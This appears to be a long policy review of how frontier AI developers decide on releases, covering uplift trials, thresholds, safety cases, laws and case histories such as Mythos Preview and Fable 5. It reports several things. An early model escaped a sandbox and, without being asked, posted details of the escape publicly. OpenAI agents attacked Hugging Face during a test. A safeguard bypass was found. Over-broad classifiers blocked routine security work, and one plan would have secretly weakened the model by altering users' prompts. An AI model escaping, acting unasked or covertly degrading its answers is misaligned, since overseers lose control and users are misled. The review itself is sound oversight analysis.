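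There is also mixed evidence about who gains most. Several experts who tested Mythos Preview thought it helped most where the user knew least, although one cautioned that people may be worse at noticing errors outside their field. In the chemistry work with Mythos 5, Anthropic found that people with more expertise got more out of the model. Both could be true, because novices have more to learn from a model and experts are better able to use what it provides and discard its mistakes.

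### A comparison from ordinary work

Programming is easier to study than weapons development, and studies of it have produced some of the same surprises. In early 2025, METR gave experienced open-source developers real tasks from their own projects and decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The tools already scored well on coding benchmarks, but these developers knew their projects well and were hard to help.

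METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. This time AI appeared to save time. The returning developers took 18% less time with it (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). But METR (2026) calls the results unreliable, because many people no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. AI would probably have saved the most time on those tasks, so the trial most likely understated the benefit.

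Asking people how much AI helps them avoids this problem, but people can misjudge the effect. In a survey from May, METR (2026) found that the median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of how much AI added to the value of their work, perhaps because they knew that people in the earlier trial had misjudged its effect. This is a reason to be cautious about the staff surveys that developers have used to judge whether AI is speeding up their research.

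Biology trials could face the same difficulty METR did. As AI becomes part of ordinary search engines and laboratory software, researchers will find it harder to recruit people who can work without it, and a comparison group with AI blocked will be less representative of how people would otherwise work.

### Trials that finish too late

Active Site's last session was on 22 August 2025, and its results came out on 18 February 2026. Righetti notes that companies launched four new frontier models during the eight-week trial. A developer usually has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, so it can't wait for a study like this.

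A trial like this can cost less than a benchmark. The trial cost $1.9 million, while Righetti puts two well-known biology benchmarks at about $0.4 million and $2.9 million. But the trial took four people more than a year of focused work, and Righetti thinks skilled staff are scarcer than money.

Righetti proposes running large trials separately from releases, perhaps every six months, to check what benchmark scores mean for real people. Between trials, developers could keep using benchmarks for each new model. This seems sensible where a company can still tighten its safeguards after a trial produces worrying results, but not for open-weight models. Righetti also advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because good ones take months to build.

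Trials with experts would be even slower, because there are fewer experts to recruit and success would be harder to define for a new discovery than for an established procedure.

### What trials miss about a determined attacker

The people in these trials were volunteers or paid participants, not attackers. Active Site's participants worked for four hours a day, could not study at home and had to stop after eight weeks, whereas an attacker might keep going for a year. But Active Site also gave them a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, and they did not have to hide their work. It tested the tasks separately, so participants did not have to combine them into a complete project. These differences could bias the results in opposite directions, and Righetti concludes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effect.

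Safeguards also affect what a trial measures. Active Site and Anthropic removed some or all of them to estimate how much help the models could give. From such results, a developer can learn about d in the earlier formula for harm, the increase in the chance of success, but almost nothing about s, the share of attempts that get past the safeguards. Zhang, Knight and colleagues mostly left safeguards in place, and 89.6% of their participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past them. That is worrying, although many of the tasks were benchmark questions, some of which developers may have meant their models to answer.

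A small trial also can't rule out that a small share of people would succeed. If none of 12 biologists produces a complete protocol, the share of similar biologists who could do so might still be as high as 22%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Even if all 77 of Active Site's participants with AI had failed, the true success rate could have been almost 4%, which would mean many successes if thousands of people tried. Ruling out a rate of one in a thousand would require about 3,000 participants, none of whom succeeded.

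*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports a pilot study, argues that researchers should give up on statistical tests of uplift and concentrate on describing how AI changes what people do. Detailed descriptions are useful. For example, Rodriguez and colleagues needed conversations and notebooks to discover that bad advice had held people back. But a developer deciding whether a model has reached a threshold also needs to know roughly how large the effect is, and with descriptions alone it would have to rely on judgement.

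Anthropic judged the Mythos Preview protocol trial by the group's average, but in the attack-planning trial, one sufficiently good plan would have counted as a warning. The second standard suits the threat better, because the attacker who matters most is unlikely to be average. Testers could go further by recruiting the most skilled and persistent people they can find, pairing them with experts in using models and giving them months. Such a trial would no longer measure how much AI helps a typical person, but it would give testers a better idea of how far an unusually capable person could go.

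## How have frameworks and laws tried to take deployment into account?

An uplift trial can improve a developer's estimate of what people achieve with a model, but the developer still has to decide about a particular release, with its own users and safeguards. Pistillo noted in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’* (2025) that a footnote to the commitments companies signed in Seoul in 2024 allowed them to define thresholds by deployment context. Most companies defined them by capability instead, and have since tried several ways to take deployment into account.

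### Judging harm with the safeguards included

OpenAI mostly leaves deployment out of its capability thresholds and considers it in a second step. Its Safety Advisory Group looks at how capable the model is, how harm could occur in the proposed deployment, how well the safeguards work, and how much risk other companies' models already pose. The group can recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or suggest safer release conditions. So OpenAI could offer a model to a few vetted customers without releasing it to the public.

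Before 2025, OpenAI had said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk" (Fortune, 2025). Now it can release a highly capable model if the safeguards are good enough. The newer approach reflects the deployed system better, but it relies on an estimate of how well the safeguards work, which is hard to check.

OpenAI also adapts its tests to how it plans to deploy a model. It tries to match what attackers could do with the access they would have, so if it plans to release the model's weights, its testers should train the model further, as an attacker could. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, watches for better elicitation techniques, and reassesses its tests as needed.

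This approach is weakest when OpenAI underestimates a model, because the safeguards are turned on only after the company has judged the model dangerous. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to the chief scientist, OpenAI did not monitor the model that escaped from its July test because it had underestimated that model.

### Thresholds that name use as well as ability

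Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy lists its thresholds under the heading "Capability or usage threshold". The entries for weapons and automated research describe what AI systems can do. The entry for misaligned AI also depends on how heavily people rely on the systems and how much access the systems have to sensitive assets. To meet this threshold, the systems must also have a moderate ability to act on their own and hide what they are doing, so that they could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.

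Anthropic expects this threshold to matter first inside major AI companies, where models may help train their successors and produce the evidence about whether those successors are safe. It might later apply to systems used in government.

Anthropic thinks a developer whose systems meet the threshold should make a strong argument that those systems will not commit such sabotage. While the danger is only plausible, the argument can be simple and rest mostly on what the models cannot do. Once the danger is harder to rule out, the developer would probably need code review, monitoring, limits on access, and evidence that its models are not inclined to deceive people. Anthropic's plan for itself is less demanding. The company will regularly report on its systems, its monitoring and the overall risk, and it expects to meet the wider recommendation but does not guarantee that it will.

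A usage threshold gives a company more ways to respond than a capability threshold does. The company can't easily make a trained model less capable, but it can take away the model's passwords or require a person to approve the model's changes.

It is harder to know when the company has crossed such a threshold. A new model's release date prompts testing, but staff may hand over their work to AI one task at a time for a year without anyone deciding that the company now relies heavily on it. A developer can at least track its own reliance on AI, but it may know little about how much a customer or a government agency relies on its models.

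Anthropic had accounted for users more simply in October 2024, when it began to vary its stronger protections by type of deployment. A model open to the public had to withstand intensive attempts to break its safeguards. For internal use and sufficiently trusted customers, Anthropic would rely on access controls and monitoring.

### Earlier warnings and internal use

Google DeepMind has tried to start assessing risk sooner. The Tracked Capability Levels in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) cover harm that is significant but not severe. A model reaches one of these levels if it could help people enough to create a material risk of smaller chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. It reaches another, for misalignment, if it can learn enough about its deployment, and get around basic oversight well enough, that Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining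 human control.

Once a model reaches the misalignment level, Google periodically reassesses the risk, including from "high-risk internal deployments". If it finds the risk from internal use unacceptable, it adds safeguards, such as monitoring the model's reasoning.

When Google assesses a release that could lead to misuse, it can consider how well the safeguards work, how many people will have access, what comparable models are already available, and how often people have tried to misuse such models. These are roughly the inputs to the earlier formula for harm, but Google does not multiply them or set a numerical limit on the result.

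The coverage of internal use has gaps. Google requires safeguards against misuse only for external deployment, because it believes background checks and access restrictions are enough to address the risk from its own staff. It requires safeguards against misalignment for both external deployments and high-risk internal ones, but not for further development. A test like the one in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face might fall outside these requirements, unless Google counted it as a high-risk internal deployment.

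Google's rules for retesting also focus on the model. Google fully reassesses a later version if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and if Google believes this could undermine its earlier case for accepting the risk. Offering an unchanged model to ten times as many people would not obviously require a full reassessment. Google might still notice the effects through its monitoring after release, and says it may then update its assessment. OpenAI's framework is clearer because it covers changes in deployment as well as in the model.

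### Thresholds based on outcomes

Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 started with a list of catastrophic outcomes to prevent. Meta worked out scenarios that could lead to them and asked whether a model would uniquely enable any of those scenarios. If it would, and Meta could not reduce the risk in the planned deployment, Meta would stop development. If the model gave significant help without making a scenario possible, Meta would hold back the release. OpenAI says Meta's framework partly informed its own criteria for which risks to track.

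This approach focuses on abilities that could help cause a disaster. A model might answer virology questions very well without making any of the scenarios more likely. But the company has to think of the right scenarios in advance, and "uniquely" is a demanding condition, because if two rival models could each give an attacker the missing help, neither uniquely enables the attack.

Some thresholds for automated AI research concern outcomes that have already happened. A model reaches one of Google's critical levels if it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress has become substantially faster than in the past. Google expects such acceleration to come from models working together as part of people's workflows, not from one model alone. The measured outcome already includes the effect of scaffolds and tools, so there is no need to guess which ones would make the difference.

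The disadvantage is that the warning comes late. Under one of OpenAI's definitions, a model reaches Critical in this area when it produces a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator. If the company waited four months to be sure, it would already have made progress that would have taken 20 months at the 2024 pace.

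It is also hard to tell what caused the outcome. In July 2026, Anthropic had to revise its threshold for automated research to address a hypothetical case in which AI tools speed up research dramatically but other factors slow it down, so the overall pace stays the same. Anthropic decided that this would not count as crossing the threshold, since the two effects might continue to cancel out. It acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

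### Setting a limit on risk

A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, so it takes deployment into account. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler et al., 2024) notes that a model's capabilities are easier to evaluate than its risk, but that a company can use a risk threshold to help decide where to set its capability thresholds.

The earlier formula shows how this would work. It multiplies the number of attempts a year (A), the share that get past the safeguards (s) and the amount by which the model raises an attempt's chance of success (d). Suppose a developer will accept at most 0.01 extra harms a year, or one a century. This limit is invented, like the other figures in the example. The highest d it can allow is

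d = 0.01 / (A × s)

| Deployment | A × s | Highest d within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted customers only | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Open to everyone, with safeguards | 2.5 | 0.004 |
| Open to everyone, with the safeguards missing | 50 | 0.0002 |

The same limit on risk therefore gives a capability threshold 25 times as strict for open access with safeguards as for vetted access. The model in the earlier example had a d of 0.02, so the developer could offer it to vetted customers, but open access would cause 0.05 extra harms a year, five times the limit.

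The developer could also keep open access and improve its safeguards. With 50 attempts a year and a d of 0.02, s would have to be 0.01 or lower, so the safeguards would have to stop at least 99% of attempts instead of 95%. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) recommend pairing requirements in this way, so that if a measure of danger reaches one level, a measure of the safeguards has to reach another.

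#### Why the inputs are hard to estimate

A developer could try to estimate d from an uplift trial. Showing that fewer than 10% of people succeed with the model's help would be enough to stay within the limit for vetted access. At 95% confidence, that takes about 30 participants and no successes. For open access with safeguards, the developer would have to show that fewer than 0.4% succeed, which takes about 750 participants and no successes. In the eight-week laboratory trial, four of the 77 people with AI completed the central tasks.

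The number of attempts is even harder to estimate. Catastrophic attacks are rare, and people who plan them do so in secret. The share of attempts that get past the safeguards can rise suddenly if someone finds a new way around them and shares it.

These uncertainties multiply, so if the estimates of A, s and d could each be too high or too low by a factor of three, the true figure for open access with safeguards could be anywhere from about 0.002 extra harms a year (if all three were too high) to 1.35 (if all three were too low), instead of 0.05. The limit of 0.01 lies within that range, so the developer could not tell whether the release was acceptable.

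A calculation like this also covers only the scenarios that someone has thought of. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that modeling every possible risk is extremely difficult, and repeats Koessler and colleagues' advice to start with a small number of scenarios. This is practical, but it treats the risk from every omitted scenario as zero. The paper also recommends risk thresholds specific enough that different evaluators with the same resources would agree on whether a model had crossed them, but two careful evaluators could easily disagree when the inputs are this uncertain.

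A limit on the harm each company may cause also does not limit the total. If ten developers each released a model that caused 0.01 extra harms a year, together the models would cause one extra harm a decade.

For now, a risk threshold is probably more useful for working out how much stricter a developer should be about open access than for deciding whether a particular model is safe. The ratio of 25 does not depend on d or the limit, so the developer only has to estimate how access and safeguards differ between the two deployments.

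### Safety cases

A safety case can include a numerical estimate, but it doesn't have to. Pistillo, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, ties the safety case to a specific setting, so the developer has to say who will use the system, which online services and physical infrastructure it can reach, and why the evidence applies there.

Pistillo argues that frameworks already rely on an unwritten safety case: if a model scores below every threshold, the company concludes that it is safe because its capabilities are not dangerous enough. He proposes that companies state this argument openly before developing a model further, before using it internally, and before releasing it, and that they commit not to proceed without a convincing case. If they later ran the system in a setting the case didn't cover, they would have to show that the argument still held.

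Safety cases address the complaint that thresholds ignore deployment. A company can quote a test score long after the model has gained new tools, but a safety argument that depends on the model having no internet access clearly fails once the model is online. Writing a safety case can also expose weak safeguards that a company's framework treats as sufficient.

Safety cases are limited by the quality of their evidence. Pistillo calls current ones "best-guess" and more useful for showing a company's reasoning than for guaranteeing safety, which is the aim of safety cases in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before anyone continues a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It treats full safety cases as an aspiration because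 each new level of capability brings complexity that is hard to foresee.

### Anthropic's change from fixed levels to arguments

Anthropic moved in this direction in February 2026. Its policy had defined a series of AI Safety Levels, each with its own safeguards, and required higher levels for more capable models. Anthropic still uses the levels to describe its existing protections. For future models, it now considers a fixed list of controls "overly rigid" and prefers to set out what a developer should be able to argue and which possible attackers the argument should cover.

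Anthropic gave two reasons besides the difficulty of telling whether a model had reached a threshold. The first was that governments had moved slowly on AI safety and were putting more weight on competition and growth. Anthropic also doubted that it could provide the strongest protections alone. RAND, for example, describes its security standard for stopping top-priority operations by the most capable states as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

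The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on all its public models and some internal ones, in which it has to estimate the risk that remains with the safeguards in place and explain why the benefits justify that risk. If the argument for going ahead depends heavily on competitors' models posing similar risks, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

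A Risk Report covers deployment better than a list of levels does, because Anthropic has to consider capabilities, threats and safeguards together. But the report can lag behind changes in use. Anthropic publishes an extra analysis between reports if it releases a significantly more capable model, or finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. The policy does not clearly require an extra analysis if customers start using an existing public model in a much riskier way.

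#### The promise to pause

According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had described its old policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it could keep the risks below acceptable levels. This implied that it would pause if it couldn't. The new version no longer contains that commitment.

Anthropic still makes two narrower promises to delay development and deployment as needed. The first applies if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The second applies if all its relevant competitors can make such an argument and its own protections are weaker than theirs. In other cases it would "strongly consider" a pause. Both promises require strong evidence about competitors, so Anthropic may rarely have to keep them.

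The old promise was also weaker than many people believed. Williams and Freund point to an escape clause that originally covered only extreme emergencies. Anthropic broadened the clause in the second version so that the company could lower its requirements if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections.

The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could lead to very expensive safeguards or even a pause. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic gave this as one justification for the change. The new policy should weaken that incentive. Anthropic declared in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated research, but a single case is not enough to show that the new policy was the reason. Some of the incentive remains, because crossing that threshold means Anthropic must get an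 outside review of any Risk Report whose public version leaves out important information.

#### For and against the new policy

Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI but giving their own views, at first disliked the change but became more positive. They compare three options Anthropic had. It could have kept the promise and paused, falling behind its competitors. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise and say why. They think the third was best, because a commitment a company won't follow is worse than an honest account of its limits.

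They also welcome the coverage of internal models and the fact that Anthropic did not weaken its existing protections. But they think the company is now more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps regulation, whereas a report that finds the risk too high and justifies going ahead would get much less attention. They note that Anthropic will "effectively be grading its own homework", and worry that other companies will weaken their promises without publishing more in return. They think Anthropic could have made more promises that did not depend on its competitors, such as minimum spending on its safety goals.

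Critics of flexible policies have a strong argument that outsiders can see when a company breaks or rewrites a fixed rule, even though the rule may be too strict or too lax. It is much harder to show that a company has broken a promise to make a good argument if the company decides what counts as good. Anthropic concedes that developers may differ greatly on what counts as good risk assessment, and would prefer that third parties decide which developers' arguments are adequate.

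Until someone has that role, the choice is between a rule that the company can rewrite and an argument that it can judge for itself. The advantage of the rule is that changes to it are public. But the rule would have to describe the danger reasonably well, and companies' repeated revisions of their thresholds suggest that this is hard to do several model generations in advance.

### How firm are the commitments?

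Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI measured how much companies commit to in their safety frameworks. They scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

| Area | Median score | Score if a company matched the best on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
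| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving measurable conditions. This matters for deployment because a company that states no limit in effect sets one through the safeguards it chooses, and outsiders cannot tell whether that limit has loosened from one release to the next.

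Companies also kept a lot of discretion over what they would do. Many wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as a pause, or would take them "as appropriate". Several measured their risk against their competitors', which Stelling and colleagues warn could let standards fall across the industry.

The scores are low partly because the study compares companies with industries that have had decades to develop their methods. The criteria also build on an earlier proposal by some of the study's researchers, and they give credit for written commitments whether or not the commitments are good or the company keeps them. The study predates Anthropic's redesign and Google's lower tier of thresholds. But a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median, so immature science doesn't explain the whole shortfall.

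### What the law requires

California's SB 53 and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI turn parts of these voluntary policies into legal duties. Under SB 53, large frontier developers must publish a framework that also covers their internal use of models. They must also report critical safety incidents and, as Williams and Freund note, submit quarterly reports on catastrophic risk. Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing the Code. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria, monitor their models after release and report serious incidents.

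California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. Stelling and colleagues point out that what counts as a violation is unclear. The penalty also gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, since a regulator could more easily prove that a company had missed a numerical limit than that it had failed to reduce a risk "sufficiently".

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is the company's account of how it meets both sets of requirements. It covers incidents that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, a much lower threshold of harm than in the Preparedness Framework. It also covers harmful manipulation, which OpenAI had dropped from the older framework. OpenAI thinks monitoring after release will often work better against this risk than testing beforehand, because influence campaigns depend on how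 people use the model.

Before release, OpenAI records why it considers the risk acceptable and which foreseeable changes could invalidate that reasoning. Listing these changes could be one of the most practical ways to take deployment into account, because the company would know in advance which new tools or users should prompt another assessment. After release, OpenAI uses classifiers, human reviewers and threat intelligence to look for signs that it needs more safeguards. If something goes wrong, it investigates the cause and decides whether it must tell the authorities. The framework covers some internal deployments, but only for the risk that a model gets around oversight.

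Anthropic says it will work towards having independent organisations read its Risk Reports with few or no redactions and publish their comments. It calls this an experiment because there are no well-established organisations or procedures for such reviews.

### OpenAI's promised revision

In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. It announced a revised version in August 2026, but when it declared Astra Critical in cybersecurity that September, it linked to the April 2025 version. OpenAI does not appear to have published the revised framework by early December.

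The company's practices have changed faster than its framework. By August it required a new kind of monitoring whenever it used reinforcement learning on its more capable models. The system samples every token and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. Constantin estimates that it requires about 20% more computing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out protections for each stage of a model's development and use. OpenAI isolates models during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely when its own staff use them, and guards against misuse and misalignment once it releases them to the public.

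## How have developers decided on release when a model neared or crossed a threshold?

Since 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have regularly been unable to show that their best models were below every threshold when deciding whether to release them. They have mostly released the models, but with added safeguards, limits on who could use them, or some functions turned off for most people.

### Precautions in biology, 2025

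In May 2025 Anthropic could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed its threshold for known biological weapons, so as a precaution it applied the stronger safeguards its policy required above that threshold. It released Opus 4 publicly with classifiers that block help with such weapons and with tighter security for the model's weights.

OpenAI took a similar step that summer. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes how the company strengthened its safeguards, expanded its testing and added security controls in June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology. In July, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and run code for its user. It treated the model as High in biology, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

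Neither decision cost much commercially, because few customers need the kind of help these safeguards block. But the precaution did not cover every user. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the gap in Anthropic's classifiers lasted from May 2025 until April 2026. During that time, one group of users had the models without a safeguard that Anthropic had relied on when it decided to release them.

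### Withholding Mythos Preview

The concern with Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, was cyberattacks. The model solved all 35 hacking challenges that Anthropic gave it from a public benchmark, in all ten attempts at each. On a larger benchmark, which involves reproducing 1,507 known flaws in open-source software, it scored 83%, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave more weight to tests with real software. With little human guidance, the model found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, and it could exploit many of them.

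Outside testers found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company network, a task they thought would take an expert more than ten hours. The network had weak defences and nobody actively protecting it. The model failed on a second simulation, of the computers that run industrial equipment, and could not find a new way out of a properly configured and updated sandbox (a closed-off environment for running code).

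These results did not require Anthropic to restrict the model under its framework, which had no threshold for cyberattacks. The company judged the model's catastrophic risks to be low overall, and said its decision against general release did not come from the framework. It gave Mythos Preview only to organisations that maintain important software, and limited them to using it for cybersecurity work. This programme, Project Glasswing, began with about 50 organisations, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*.

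Anthropic monitored how these partners used the model but did not block requests that its cyber classifiers flagged, because defenders often need to do the same things as attackers. In the earlier formula for harm, Anthropic reduced the number of attempts, A, but left the share that get past the safeguards, s, close to 1. For a general release, it planned to block uses that are almost never innocent, such as writing computer worms, and, in most cases, to block riskier work that defenders also do, such as developing exploits.

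Restricted access gives defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers have an equally good tool. That time may be short. Anthropic released a public version of the next model nine weeks later, and by then the UK AI Security Institute had found that another developer's model was about as good at expert cyber tasks. Restricted access helps the chosen organisations most. A small company benefits when a Glasswing partner repairs software the company uses, but the company can't use the model to check its own software.

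In his commentary on the August risk report, Mowshowitz finds it odd that Anthropic still leaves cyberattacks out of the main threats it assesses. He understands the argument that they may not be catastrophic enough on their own, but thinks the company has to deal with them in practice. The Mythos Preview decision supports his view, because Anthropic considered the model's cyberattack ability serious enough to withhold its best model from the public. Yet it had not said in advance what would justify imposing or ending that restriction.

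Anthropic had also held a 24-hour review of the model's alignment before making an early version widely available inside the company on 24 February. It had never held such a review before internal use, and it wanted some assurance that the model would not damage internal systems.

The review did not catch everything. In a later test of an early version already in internal use, a simulated user told the model to escape from a sandbox and send a message to the researcher. It did both, then posted details of its escape on several obscure but public websites without being asked. Anthropic says that all the severe incidents of this kind involved early versions, and that its most effective training against such behaviour came afterwards.

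### One model, two products

When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, it said it hoped to offer similar abilities to everyone once it had strong enough safeguards. On 9 June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted partners. The two models have the same weights and differ only in their safeguards.

Anthropic gave Fable 5 new classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, for attempts to train other models on its output, and for work on building frontier AI. If one of them detects a forbidden topic in Anthropic's own apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the app notifies the user. When customers reach the model through their own software, the request fails unless they have arranged for a weaker model to take over. According to SC Media, the cyber safeguard first checks the model's internal activity for signs of misuse,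 and a second classifier makes the final decision on anything suspicious.

The same weights therefore have two sets of cyber scores. Mythos 5 scored far higher than Opus 4.8 at developing exploits, while Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8 because Opus 4.8 often answered in its place. The Fable score is a better guide to what an ordinary customer can do, and the Mythos score is a better guide to what someone could do after stealing the weights or getting around the classifiers. A user blocked by the classifiers still gets any help that Opus 4.8 provides.

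In biology, Anthropic went further than its threshold judgment required. It treated the model as able to help with known weapons but judged that it fell short of the threshold for novel ones. It still restricted advanced biology research in Fable 5, because it thought the model might now be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas, and it began a programme to give vetted scientists access to the full abilities. It also conceded that a determined, well-resourced state attacker would have a significant chance of getting the unprotected model, for example by stealing the weights, which classifiers would not prevent.

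#### Complaints about blocking

Many users thought the safeguards blocked too much. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that Fable 5 automatically rerouted his routine incident response and attack detection work. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of biology questions that trigger the switch "sometimes comically" broad. Anthropic acknowledged that it had put coverage ahead of precision to launch sooner.

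Anthropic said in its launch announcement that more than 95% of sessions involved no switch to the older model. That is compatible with Lee's experience, because an average over all users is little evidence of what happens to the people whose work most resembles an attacker's. If one user in fifty worked in security and had every session rerouted, 98% of sessions would still run normally.

Another objection concerned the limits on using Fable 5 to build frontier AI. At launch, Anthropic did not plan to tell users when these limits applied. Fable 5 would keep answering, but Anthropic would make it less effective, for example by altering the user's prompt. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* argued that this misled users, and that the measure looked more like an attempt to protect Anthropic's market position than a safety precaution. Anthropic said its reason was to avoid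 speeding up developers who might build equally dangerous models with weaker safeguards.

Critics were right to object to the secrecy. Besides affecting customers, a hidden limit could lead outside testers to measure a weakened model unknowingly and report too low a score for its ability to do AI research. On 11 June Anthropic replaced the hidden limits with a visible switch to an Opus model. It is harder to tell whether the limits had a commercial motive, because restricting competitors' use of the model would serve both safety and commercial purposes.

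### Nineteen days offline

On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. The company had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the order gave no details of the security concern.

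The government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the model identified several software flaws for the researchers and, in one case, produced code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that all eight other models it tried could produce the same demonstration.

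Anthropic argued that one narrow bypass should not be enough to justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, because nobody can yet make a model that resists every bypass. Before launch, testers had spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards without finding a universal bypass, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden help. The company said that almost no developer could release a new frontier model under the government's standard.

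The dispute was mostly about how to judge a failure of the safeguards. A bypass adds little risk if it only gives people help they could easily get elsewhere, and Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that this was true of the reported cases. It is weaker evidence about what else the technique could do, and it comes from a company with a large stake in the outcome. The government did not include its evidence in the order, so outsiders can't properly compare the two sides. Anthropic says government testers agreed that its safeguards were extraordinarily strong, both before and after the changes it then made.

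On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. Bove (2026) describes them as more than 100 companies and federal agencies in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and the public version returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupted ordinary programming work more often.

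Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, and more staff and computing for joint testing. With Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others, it also began to draft a common scale for rating how serious a bypass is. Its proposal has four criteria:

- how far the bypass takes a user beyond existing tools;
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with;
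- how much effort it takes to turn it into an attack;
- how easily other people could find it.

A shared scale would make disagreements between developers and governments more specific. It would have helped in June, since Anthropic based its case on the first criterion. But better measurements alone might not have prevented the order. Bove also describes a poor relationship between the company and the administration, which had earlier labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare.

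### Model 2 and the next public release

In August, Anthropic disclosed a stronger internal model, Model 2, and said it had no plans to release it. Safety may not have been the reason. According to *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it does not intend to sell, and that Model 2 was one of these. The company described Model 2 as a noticeable improvement on Mythos 5 for many internal tasks, though a smaller advance than Mythos Preview had been.

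SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff used Model 2 heavily, including to write software, generate training data for other models and automate engineering work. A model can therefore meet Anthropic's usage threshold for misaligned AI even if it has no customers. The article also reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

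Keeping a model private may also help a company get ahead. An AI analyst told Axios that if other developers slowed down while Anthropic did not pause internally, Anthropic would probably be the first to reach artificial general intelligence. The prediction is speculative, but it points to a weakness in judging a company's caution by what it sells, since Anthropic could withhold every new model from the public and still use each one to build the next.

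On 1 September, Anthropic repeated the split release with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It again treated the model as able to help with known biological weapons and judged that the model did not cross the threshold for novel ones, but kept the stricter biology safeguards. Mythos 5.1 had the strongest cyber abilities of any model the company had released.

Yet Anthropic loosened one of the public version's cyber restrictions. Anyone could use Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code, which helps programmers secure their own work. The company kept a wide safety margin around more dangerous requests, and said the new classifiers raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch. It had not found any critical-severity bypass.

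Anthropic also provides limited access to a restricted model, Mythos 5.1, through Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code for flaws and suggests repairs for a person to review. The product is available to all Anthropic's enterprise customers, who get some of the model's defensive help but can't make whatever requests they like of the model. This could reach far more defenders than a list of trusted partners, although its safety depends on how hard it is to make the product do something else.

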